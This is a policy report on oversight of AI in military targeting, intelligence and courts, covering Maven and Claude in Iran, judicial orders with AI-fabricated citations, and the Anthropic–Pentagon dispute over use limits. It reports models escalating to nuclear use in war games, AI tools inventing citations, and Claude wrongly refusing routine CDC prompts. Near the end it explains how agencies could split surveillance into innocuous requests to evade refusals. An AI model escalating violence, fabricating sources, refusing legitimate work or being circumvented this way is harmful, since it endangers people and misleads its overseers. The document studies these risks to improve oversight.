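Before the armed forces use a new weapon, military lawyers review whether the law bans it outright and whether troops can direct it at a military target. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, so it may not get this review. Other lawyers advise commanders on individual strikes, but they depend on the file they are given. At Minab, that file described a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

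Legal reviews are also getting shorter for some equipment, such as systems that shoot down or disable drones. Under a memo Hegseth signed in September 2026, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the system. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so some details may have changed (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

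There is a good case for speed here, since troops without a counter-drone system may die while waiting for approval. If the Pentagon extended the same approach to AI software, much would depend on whether it considered a new model version a material change.

Commanders have the clearest power to stop a strike, but the pace of targeting limits how well they can use it. In the Iran campaign, Maven's reported 13,000 targets in 38 days averaged about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so each person had more than four minutes per target, but each extra hour of checking per target would have taken about 340 working hours a day, or more than 40 full-time reviewers.

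#### Inspectors general and Congress

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and interview staff. But the law allows the defense secretary to block an inquiry into operational plans, intelligence or certain other secret matters if national security requires it. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

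Congress can cut off a program's funding, and doing so for Maven should be easier once it is a program of record. But members first have to know that something is wrong, and the Pentagon controls most of the information, as it did after Minab. Few members have staff who both hold the necessary clearances and understand how these systems fail.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Nearly everything the public knows about the military's use of Claude in combat came from leaks. The companies did announce that Anthropic had made its models available to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir in 2024. On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Almost six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation. Axios reported that Claude had been used during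 the raid as well as in preparation for it, but could not establish what it had done.

Summarizing radio intercepts, translating a document and recommending where to land would all count as "use," but they carry very different risks. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation. An administration official told Axios that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with partners outside routine technical matters.

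The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude in operations against Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. According to the Washington Post's unnamed sources, Maven, running with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed without naming Claude that his forces used advanced AI tools to sift large amounts of data, and said that humans made the final decisions.

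Public evidence supports the claim that AI helped the military process targets in Iran. The evidence that Claude was involved comes from several news reports that cite unnamed sources, and nobody has published records showing how often officers followed its suggestions or how many were wrong. The published accounts of Minab do not establish that a language model added the school to the target list or moved it up the list.

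Leaks are an unreliable way to monitor these systems. The reports appeared during a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, when people on both sides had reasons to talk to journalists. A less controversial supplier might not have attracted this attention. Anthropic says it cannot see how its models are used on the Pentagon's networks, so it could not have settled the question itself.

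### War games played by language models

Researchers who cannot see classified systems have tested similar models in simulated crises. Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, published the best-known recent study in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

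At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and won none of them, but in games with a known final turn it escalated sharply and won three quarters.

The 95% figure is weak evidence about how likely an AI system is to recommend a real nuclear strike. The sample was small, with three models playing 21 games under similar rules, and Payne designed the crises to be severe. The study also had no human players for comparison. If human experts had used tactical weapons in 90% of the same games, the result would mostly reflect the game's design. The models may also have recognized that they were playing a game. None of the three is current, so the rates should not be applied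 to the models agencies use now.

In an earlier experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts, playing in teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and ran the same scenario with language models from OpenAI. The humans and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the models a lot. Those models date from 2024 or before, so the experiment's design is now more useful than its results.

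In 2025, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI tested the foreign-policy preferences of seven AI models. They gave each model 400 expert-written scenarios, varied the countries involved, and asked it to choose between responses. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to recommend more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recommendations also varied by country. These models are now out of date, but an intelligence agency could use the same method to check whether its own tool gives different advice about two countries when the facts are otherwise identical.

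The deadline effect in Payne's games is the finding testers can use most directly. A military tool may behave acceptably in an evaluation with no deadline but recommend something more drastic when its instructions mention a strike window that closes in an hour. Testers can check for this by giving the tool the same file with and without the deadline.

The military reportedly uses Claude to sort intelligence for people who then make the decisions, and none of these studies matches that use. In that role a model could influence a war without recommending one, for example by leaving a doubt out of a summary. A more realistic experiment would give cleared analysts old intelligence files with known outcomes. Half would work with the tool and half without it, and some files would contain a planted error, such as a school still listed as the military site it used to be. The military could then measure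 whether the tool helps analysts notice the error or makes them more confident in it.

### Foreign overseers who can open the files

Some democracies give independent bodies direct access to their intelligence services' records. They show that outsiders can inspect secret systems routinely.

In the UK, a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must both approve warrants for most intrusive surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads this work and employs inspectors who visit the agencies and examine how they used their powers. Officials must by law help the inspectors access the relevant systems. The commissioner also has a panel of technical advisers. Since 2024, the agencies have had a lighter procedure for holding large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. The agencies wanted this procedure partly for training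 AI. A judicial commissioner must still approve the categories of data.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine national security work in any federal department and see almost any record, however secret, except cabinet confidences. This breadth helps when one agency collects the data, another builds the model and a third acts on the output. NSIRA has begun a review of how Canada's security bodies use and govern AI. But its recommendations are not binding, so a minister can leave a system running even after NSIRA finds it unlawful. A separate Intelligence Commissioner can refuse some authorizations before the activity begins.

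The Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services has direct access to the computer systems of the civilian and military intelligence services, so a reviewer can look something up without first asking the service to choose the documents. In investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs, the committee can order the services to stop certain activities and destroy data under a temporary law that took effect in 2024. The government can appeal such orders to the country's highest administrative court.

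| Body | Direct access to secret records | Power to stop an activity |
|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes, for surveillance powers | Yes, by refusing a warrant |
| Canadian review agency | Yes, except cabinet confidences | No |
| Dutch review committee | Yes, including the services' computer systems | Yes, in some cyber investigations |

These bodies mostly oversee intelligence, and none supervises an army's choice of targets in the way a targeting tool would require. A judge can spend a day or two on a surveillance warrant, but could not spend that long on each of 340 targets. Overseers of a targeting tool would have to approve the system and its limits in advance, then review a sample of strikes afterward.

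An oversight body's access to classified material is of little use if the government can remove the body's members. In the United States, judges approve some surveillance, and members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified material about counterterrorism programs. But in January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to open new investigations.

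### Cleared outside assessors

One proposal would give security clearances to a standing group of outside specialists and let them test AI systems where the agencies run them. One precedent is the JASON group of academic scientists, which has advised the US government on secret technical questions since 1960. Similarly, the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can call on cleared outside lawyers to argue against the government or explain technology.

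In the Iran campaign, such assessors could have drawn 300 targets at random from the 13,000 and compared each database entry with recent imagery. If 1% of all entries, or about 130, were out of date, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could have started with a smaller sample before the first strikes, when finding an error would still have saved people.

Security officials object that each assessor given access is another possible leak, and that a report on a system's weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy. The second objection is stronger. Twenty assessors would add about 0.02% to the more than 100,000 people who already use Maven, but a list of reliable ways to deceive the system is more sensitive than what most users see. To reduce the risk, assessors could work on the agency's own computers, keep no copies and divide the system between them so that only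 a few see the full results.

Assessors could also become too friendly with the agency that gives them access and future work. Fixed terms and a duty to report to Congress as well as the agency would help. Assessors would still need an agreed list of findings that require the agency to stop, because an assessor who can only write a classified warning has little more power than the inspector general.

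### More audit capacity for GAO

GAO can already examine classified programs, and its staff hold clearances. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. But the law lets the president exempt some foreign intelligence and counterintelligence activities from GAO oversight, and the intelligence agencies have long resisted reviews of their sources and methods.

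GAO is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. A Senate committee called for the review of responsible AI in 2024, and GAO published it in October 2026, when a commercial model new in 2024 was already out of date. More technical staff would let GAO run several smaller reviews at once, or test a system itself instead of surveying the officials in charge of it.

GAO could not make the Pentagon act even if it worked faster. It has asked lawmakers to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two earlier recommendations, one on who handles AI collaboration and one on identifying the AI workforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Extra auditors would therefore help most if Congress made some of a program's funding depend on fixing the problems they found.

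Defense officials can fairly say that audits take up the time of the few people who understand a system. Better records would reduce that burden. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 already requires AI services that help write the Pentagon's proprietary software to let designated officials audit and monitor their use. It also requires software teams to record which model versions they used. If the military can keep such records for programming, secrecy is not a good reason to go without them for targeting. The targeting records would need tighter protection, and GAO would need a right to read them.

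### Protected disclosures to Congress

An analyst who sees a targeting tool repeat an error may know of a problem that no auditor will find. Intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Members of the armed forces have separate protection when they communicate with Congress.

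The whistleblower route can fail when the complaint concerns powerful people. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks after Justice Department lawyers disputed that it qualified as urgent under the law. The congressional intelligence committees learned of the complaint because the inspector general told them it existed.

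AI makes it harder to tell what qualifies as an urgent concern. The term typically covers serious abuses and violations of law, but not differences of opinion about policy. An analyst who believes that a model misses outdated listings 3% of the time may not know whether that qualifies. Congress could settle the doubt by naming events that always qualify, such as operating a system that has not undergone its required tests or switching off a log.

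Many of the people who understand these tools work for the companies that supply them. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect employees of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities or violations of law to the government. Employees who do classified work would also need to know which cleared person they may tell, because sending an otherwise lawful complaint to the wrong person can be a crime.

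Security officials worry that more protection for whistleblowers will encourage people to reveal secrets over ordinary workplace disputes. A channel to cleared committee staff keeps the secret inside the government and gives an employee an alternative to calling a journalist. Leaders can also discourage complaints through retaliation that is hard to prove, such as moving an analyst to dull work. An inspector general could look for such retaliation by comparing the careers of people who complained with those of similar colleagues over the next few years.

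## AI in the courts: who can monitor judges' tools

Most of the auditors and inspectors described so far work for the executive or the legislature. If one of them read a judge's requests to an AI tool, the government could learn how the judge was thinking about a case to which it is a party. Courts therefore need other monitors, and must separate what those monitors may see from what must stay private.

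### What judges use AI for

AI can affect a judgment in several ways, and some leave the judge less chance to notice an error.

| Use | Example | How it can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and translation | In Kerala, India, trial courts have had to record witness testimony with speech-recognition software since November 2025 | A misheard answer becomes evidence |
| Research and summaries | AI features in legal databases such as Westlaw | The judge never sees a fact or precedent that the summary omits |
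| Drafting | Jury instructions and procedural histories in US federal courts | An invented citation or a slanted account enters a binding document |
| Risk scores | Bail hearings, as in Dane County | A high score moves the judge toward stricter conditions |
| Proposed decisions | Learned Hand's draft tentative rulings in Los Angeles | The judge adopts a result that he or she would not have reached alone |

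*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Judges used tools built for lawyers more often than general chatbots.

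With 112 replies, the 62% figure has a sampling margin of error of about nine percentage points. The 390 judges who did not reply are a larger source of doubt. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of them had used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. Only six appeal judges replied, so the survey shows little about appeal courts.

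The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, took part in interviews with 13 state and federal judges for *Judicial use of generative AI*. All 13 used generative AI, but they were early adopters, so the interviews do not show how common its use is among judges. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the judges found it most useful for administrative work, and that some also used it to summarize long filings or draft written work. One federal magistrate judge recently used an AI tool to research a question during a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

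### Judicial independence as a limit on monitoring

Judges must be able to rule against the government without fear of retaliation. The US government prosecutes every federal criminal case and defends its agencies in many civil ones. Suppose a judge asks an AI assistant for the best arguments against a deportation order, then asks for draft rulings for each side. If the Justice Department could read the log, its lawyers would know before she ruled which of their arguments had failed to convince her. Like any official who knows their queries are logged, she might also be less candid with the assistant.

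Courts also protect judges' deliberation. They normally keep a judge's notes, early drafts and conversations with law clerks from the parties and the public, because judges need to be able to try out an idea and abandon it. A judge's requests to an AI assistant are often much like notes to a clerk.

Records of judges' behavior can also help someone predict or punish them. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training separate models on the past decisions of identified judges and comparing their outputs on the same case. A government that had such models and some control over which judge hears a case could try to choose a favorable judge. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' identities to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices. The ban protects judges from this kind of pressure, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to discover whether a judge's rulings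 changed after a court introduced an AI tool.

Courts can disclose a tool's name, price, test results and security failures without compromising their independence, because these facts reveal nothing about how a judge will rule. A court could keep two records. The first would show administrators which tool and model version staff used, for what type of task, and whether an automatic check found every citation. The second would hold prompts and drafts, sealed under the court's control, and only a panel of judges investigating a specific problem could open it. Administrators should see totals for the whole court rather than individual entries, because even the time of a request can reveal something about a pending case.

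### Who can monitor instead

Court administrations can approve tools and test them before judges get access. New York's court policy, summarized by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists approved products, requires training and bars the use of generative AI in judicial decision-making. California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) set out plans for a court rule on AI policies and a separate standard for judicial officers. The adopted rule is binding on the courts, but the standard is only advisory for judges using AI in their work deciding cases. This division respects judicial independence, but it means the rules are weakest for the most consequential uses of AI.

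A court administration may also lack independence from the government. In England and Wales, the service that runs the courts is an agency of the Ministry of Justice, so it should not hold judges' prompts without safeguards that the judiciary controls.

Many countries have judicial councils, bodies made up largely of judges that manage or discipline the judiciary. Their members can examine confidential material without passing it to a minister. In the US federal system, anyone can file a misconduct complaint, and councils of judges can investigate it, but they cannot punish a judge simply for ruling wrongly. Judges may also be lenient with colleagues. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, has long proposed an inspector general inside the judicial branch. Opponents worry that Congress could use the office to pressure judges.

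The parties to a case have the strongest reason to look for errors because the ruling binds them, and they usually know the record best. But they see only the order and may not know that AI contributed to it. A party without a lawyer may also be unable to check a citation.

### How two federal orders went wrong

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix, a drug company. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. Both judges withdrew their orders on July 23.

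Neals (2025) told the federal courts' administrative office in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. An early draft of the opinion then reached the public docket by mistake, before the usual checks. Defense lawyers' July 22 letter to the court listed three cases whose outcomes or holdings the opinion had misstated, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The opinion also contained invented quotations.

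By then, plaintiffs suing Outlook Therapeutics had cited the flawed CorMedix opinion to support their own arguments. They withdrew the citation after the other side objected, Today's General Counsel reports in *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*.

Wingate (2025) similarly explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize public information on the docket, and that an unreviewed draft was then docketed instead of the final one. This does not fully explain the result, because much of the order's content did not come from the docket. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who are not in the record, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s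 orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026).

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days after the order. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that still carried the original date, and he refused to put the first version back on the public docket. *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025) reports that he also ruled he had no obligation to explain the mistakes. The original remained publicly available only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

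### The Senate inquiry and the interim guidance

Grassley wrote to both judges in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes his questions, which included whether staff had used generative AI and whether they had entered confidential case information. He also asked the judges to restore their original orders to the docket.

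The inquiry established which tools the staff had used and led both judges to describe new controls. Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one. Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printout of each cited case to the final version. Both judges said no one had entered confidential information into the tools. These accounts come from the judges' own letters, which are dated a day apart and share several sentences almost word for word.

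Wingate's check addresses fake citations more directly than a ban does, because a clerk cannot print a case that does not exist. Neals's intern had already ignored two bans, so a third may not achieve much. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors also criticized the ban because they see more benefit in learning to use the technology. A ban is also hard to define now that ordinary legal databases include AI. Both judges disclosed that even their citation-checking software uses it.

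The judiciary had sent interim guidance to all federal courts on July 31, 2025, eight days after the withdrawals and before the Senate inquiry. Under the guidance, judges and staff should not delegate core judicial functions such as deciding cases, should independently verify all AI output, and should take extreme care with novel legal questions (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

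These are recommendations, so they led to few changes that an outsider could check. The office's description does not mention any required logs, incident reports or published tests. The office also acknowledged that it does not systematically track sanctions or other official action over AI errors in court filings. In December 2025, more than four months after the guidance, 24% of the judges who answered a survey by Jaitley and colleagues had no official AI policy for their chambers, and 45.5% said their court administration had not offered them training.

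The rules are still local. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Indiana has left each trial court to adapt a set of model policies (Indiana Court Times, 2026). Local rules let courts fit a policy to their staff and caseload, but error rates are hard to compare between courts that record different things.

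### What appeals catch and what they miss

The Mississippi case reached the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, after Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction in August 2025. On October 22, 2026, the court vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

The replacement order still cited a Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist, and the later injunction incorporated that order by reference. This came to light at oral argument on appeal, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air. A local news outlet had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, three months before Wingate assured the Senate that he had improved his checks.

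Appeal judges can catch this kind of error, even when nobody knows how it arose, because it is visible in the written order. They can look up a citation and decide whether the lower court misread a precedent, which the panel said Wingate had also done. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce ruling that relied on nonexistent cases. A lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it, so a log of the court's own AI tools would not have revealed the problem.

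Many errors never reach an appeal. If the losing side appeals one order in ten, and flawed orders are no more likely than others to be appealed, appeal judges will never see nine in ten of the flawed orders. Appeals also take time. The Mississippi injunction stood for 14 months, and someone wrongly jailed before trial may be released before an appeal court reads the file.

An appeal court would also struggle to notice what an AI tool left out. If an AI summary omits the one medical report that supports a disability claim, the ruling may still read well and cite only real cases. The claimant's lawyer might notice that the judge ignored the report but would probably blame the judge rather than the tool. Appeal courts give trial judges considerable freedom on matters such as sentencing and witness credibility, so a tool could make hundreds of sentences slightly harsher while each stayed within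 the range an appeal court would accept. Someone would have to compare many cases to detect the increase.

### Brazil's rules for court AI

Brazil assigns the monitoring of judges' AI tools to its National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration and discipline. Nine of its 15 members are judges, and the others are prosecutors, lawyers and citizens chosen by Congress. The council cannot overturn rulings and has no authority over the Supreme Federal Court.

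CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) sets rules for developing, governing, auditing and monitoring AI in the courts. It replaced a 2020 resolution and sorts tools by what they do.

| Class | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Predicting from someone's personal traits whether they will commit a crime, as grounds for a ruling; scoring people by social situation to judge their claims | Courts may not develop or use the tool |
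| High risk | Profiling people; weighing evidence; applying the law to the facts of a case | Impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring |
| Low risk | Transcription; anonymizing documents; supporting drafts that a judge supervises and completes | Periodic monitoring and review |

The first row depends on what information a risk score uses and how a judge relies on it, so a score such as Dane County's would need close examination. CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) puts even tools that merely support the user on its high-risk list. An official therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category just by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as US agencies have done with the "principal basis" test.

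The boundary between low-risk and high-risk uses is still hard to apply to a language model. Drafting supporting text for a ruling is low-risk if the judge supervises it, but drawing a conclusion about how the law applies to the facts is high-risk. A tool that drafts a complete ruling does both. A court that wants to avoid audits has a reason to describe the tool as a writing aid.

A national committee on court AI can review such classifications. According to Itabira Online, its 15 members include representatives of the bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders. The committee can also assess whether judges and staff should use particular commercial products.

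Courts register their AI systems on Sinapses, a platform on which they can also train and share models. This gives the council one place to look for duplicated or misclassified tools. For generative AI, the resolution also addresses the privacy of deliberation. Judges can choose whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. An auditor can then select AI-assisted rulings for review without first asking judges whether they used AI, but the parties don't get the same information.

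What the rules require is much clearer than how well this works in practice. The council counted 140 AI projects in the courts in 2023, up from 111 a year earlier. In its 2024 survey, about half of the responding judges said they had used generative AI. These figures show why Brazil wanted stronger rules, but they predate the resolution. A count of registered systems would not show whether auditors had examined them or found anything wrong.

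An earlier case suggests that Brazil also relied on the parties to catch errors. In 2023 a losing lawyer noticed that a federal judge's ruling cited precedents that did not exist, and the council opened an investigation. The judge blamed a staff member's mistake with ChatGPT. Under the new resolution, the court should have its own record that AI contributed to such a ruling, but someone would still have to check the precedents to discover that they were false. Brazilian legal scholars also expect problems with training, technical difficulty in carrying out audits, and trouble making human supervision effective.

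### Guidance in England and Wales

England and Wales rely more on the individual judge. Senior judges first published AI guidance in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. The guidance says AI may be useful for summarizing text, preparing presentations and administrative work, but recommends against using public chatbots for legal analysis or for research the judge cannot verify. Judges must not enter private information into public chatbots, and they remain personally responsible for anything issued in their name.

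Judges generally do not have to disclose how they prepared a decision, but some choose to. In a 2025 tax case, *VP Evans v HMRC*, Judge Christopher McNall explained that he had used AI to summarize documents and had checked the result. He decided the application on written submissions, so he was not relying on AI to assess a witness. His disclosure let the parties check how the summary influenced the decision.

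The guidance is short and protects independence well, but it creates no automatic record like Brazil's. If a judge uses a chatbot carelessly and discloses nothing, a monitor has little to examine unless the parties notice an error.

### Judicial AI under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Tools for purely administrative work, such as anonymizing judgments, fall outside the category. Under the Act's recitals, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. Entries for court tools go into the public part of the EU database, unlike those for policing and migration.

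The Act assigns supervision of these tools to data protection regulators or similar authorities, but their work must not affect judicial independence or interfere with courts acting in their judicial role. EU data protection law already bars ordinary regulators from supervising how courts handle personal data when they decide cases. A regulator should still be able to examine the supplier's documents and test a copy of the product on fictional cases. It is less clear whether the regulator could read a judge's prompts after a complaint, and national courts may have to settle that once the duties start to apply.

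### Experiments that give models and judges the same cases

Researchers can compare models with judges by giving both the same fictional case. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago used an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges decided a war crimes appeal. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the precedent supported or weakened his conviction.

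The human judges treated the sympathetic defendant more leniently, and the precedent made little measurable difference. GPT-4o instead followed the precedent, and the defendant's character did not noticeably affect its decisions. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it decide more like the human judges, but this did not work.

The experiment had only about 15 judges on each side of a comparison, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 45 percentage points or more. Precedent may therefore have influenced the judges more than it appeared to. A hundred runs of one model show how consistently that model answers, so they are not equivalent to answers from a group of judges. Another model may have a different bias, and GPT-4o is now long out of date.

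Posner and Saran repeated the approach in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a road accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in a separate experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. This could mean that the model applies the law more reliably, or that judges depart from the rules when strict application seems unjust. People disagree about how much freedom judges should have to do that. The judges also had limited time and none of the help they get from clerks and lawyers in a real court.

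Many legal questions have no correct answer that a researcher can look up, such as when a judge has to decide whether a driver acted "reasonably." *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) studies whether models track human judgments of this kind, which is a different test from whether they follow a clear precedent. Matching the average person would not show that a model's answer was fair.

A model may also be too easy to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models of differing ability act as advocates and gave the same randomly generated prompts to 20 models or configurations acting as judges. This design separates the advocate's effect from the judge's. If stronger advocates win more often with equally good legal points, a court tool could favor the party that can afford better drafting. Human judges can have the same weakness, so a court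 should measure it in both its judges and its tools.

Draft quality is another problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. The examiners found that the most advanced models' answers looked like authentic judicial documents at first glance but did not hold up to careful reading. Newer models would probably do better, but a more polished draft can make the remaining errors harder to notice.

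### How a court could test a drafting tool

A court can start by testing its AI tool on motions it has already decided. To check for invented citations, the tool would draft rulings on 300 of these motions, and a separate program would look up every cited case in a legal database. If each citation has a 0.5% chance of being false and errors are independent, a draft with 20 citations has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995^20) of containing at least one false citation. The court should therefore report the share of drafts with an error as well as the error rate per citation.

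Looking up citations would not have caught the CorMedix errors in which the cases were real but their outcomes were misstated. A lawyer has to read a random sample of the cited decisions and check that each supports the sentence that cites it. Testers should also plant false citations in the parties' briefs to see whether the tool repeats them, since real filings contain such citations. Damien Charlotin's database had grown to 1,600 court documents with AI hallucinations from 35 countries by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The database relies on volunteers' reports, so it cannot show how common such filings are.

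Testers can check whether irrelevant facts affect the drafts by copying a case and changing only a name, a nationality or a sympathetic detail, as in the war crimes experiment. They should also change a fact that does matter, such as whether someone missed a filing deadline, because a tool that gave the same answer to every case would pass the first test.

Testers should judge a draft's stability by running the model repeatedly, not by the model's apparent confidence. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which two measures of a model's confidence sharply disagreed. For one question, the implied chance that the answer would flip was at least 28% by one measure and at most 3.5% by the other. The same paper cites research that found human judges granted parole less often as a session went on and more often after a meal break. Other researchers dispute the cause, but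 a court should compare the tool with how judges actually decide instead of assuming that they are perfectly consistent.

None of these tests measures how the draft affects the judge. To find out, the court could ask volunteer judges to decide fictional motions and randomly give them a draft that grants the motion, a draft that denies it, or no draft. If judges grant 60% of motions after reading a favorable draft and 40% of the same motions after reading an unfavorable one, the draft has changed one decision in five.

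Thirty judges deciding ten motions each would provide 100 decisions for each type of draft. That is enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, though the exact figure depends on how much the same judge's decisions resemble each other. Some influence is desirable when the draft is right, so the court should include motions on which experienced judges agree on the answer, and give some participants a wrong draft. It can then measure how often a good draft prevents a mistake and how often a bad one causes one.

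The studies with 31 and 61 federal judges show that judges can be recruited for controlled experiments on a small scale, though *The Judge Variable* calls recruiting them impractical. Training sessions would give courts an easy opportunity to run such experiments. Judges may be more willing to take part if the court's own researchers run the test, publish only group results and delete the individual answers, so that no minister or litigant can find out which judge followed a bad draft.

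## Limits set by suppliers: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most of the monitors described so far work for some part of government. A company that sells AI to an agency can also limit what officials do with it. In 2026, a dispute over two such limits on Anthropic's model Claude moved from contract negotiations to two federal courts.

### What a supplier can enforce

Suppliers usually set use restrictions in a contract or a usage policy, which lists uses that customers agree to avoid. They can also train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that check requests and outputs, vet customers, or withdraw the service. Several of these measures depend on the supplier itself running the model and seeing how customers use it.

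Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. It also cannot alter a model or shut it down after handing it over, according to the undisputed facts that Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Limit | What it can do on a closed network |
|---|---|
| Contract term or usage policy | It binds the agency, but the supplier learns of a breach only if someone reveals it |
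| Trained refusal | It works with nobody watching, because it is part of the model |
| Filter | It blocks requests only if the customer runs it and allows it to block |
| Vetting of customers | It controls who gets the model, not what they do with it later |
| Withdrawal of service | The supplier cannot switch off an installed model, but can decline to provide the next one |

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a filter that gives prompts a risk score. The filter cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector general with access to the scores could use them to choose which prompts to read.

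A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests without seeing how an agency uses it, but these refusals are crude. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Refusals also depend on what the model can infer from the request. A request to list the vehicles in a satellite image may not reveal whether the list is for an analyst to read or for targeting a missile. An agency could also divide mass surveillance into thousands of requests that each look like routine record matching.

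A supplier's vetting of its customers works best when few rivals can match its product. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), US public-sector security teams must pass Anthropic's verification program before they can use Mythos 5.2, its model for finding software flaws, on Amazon's government cloud.

### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

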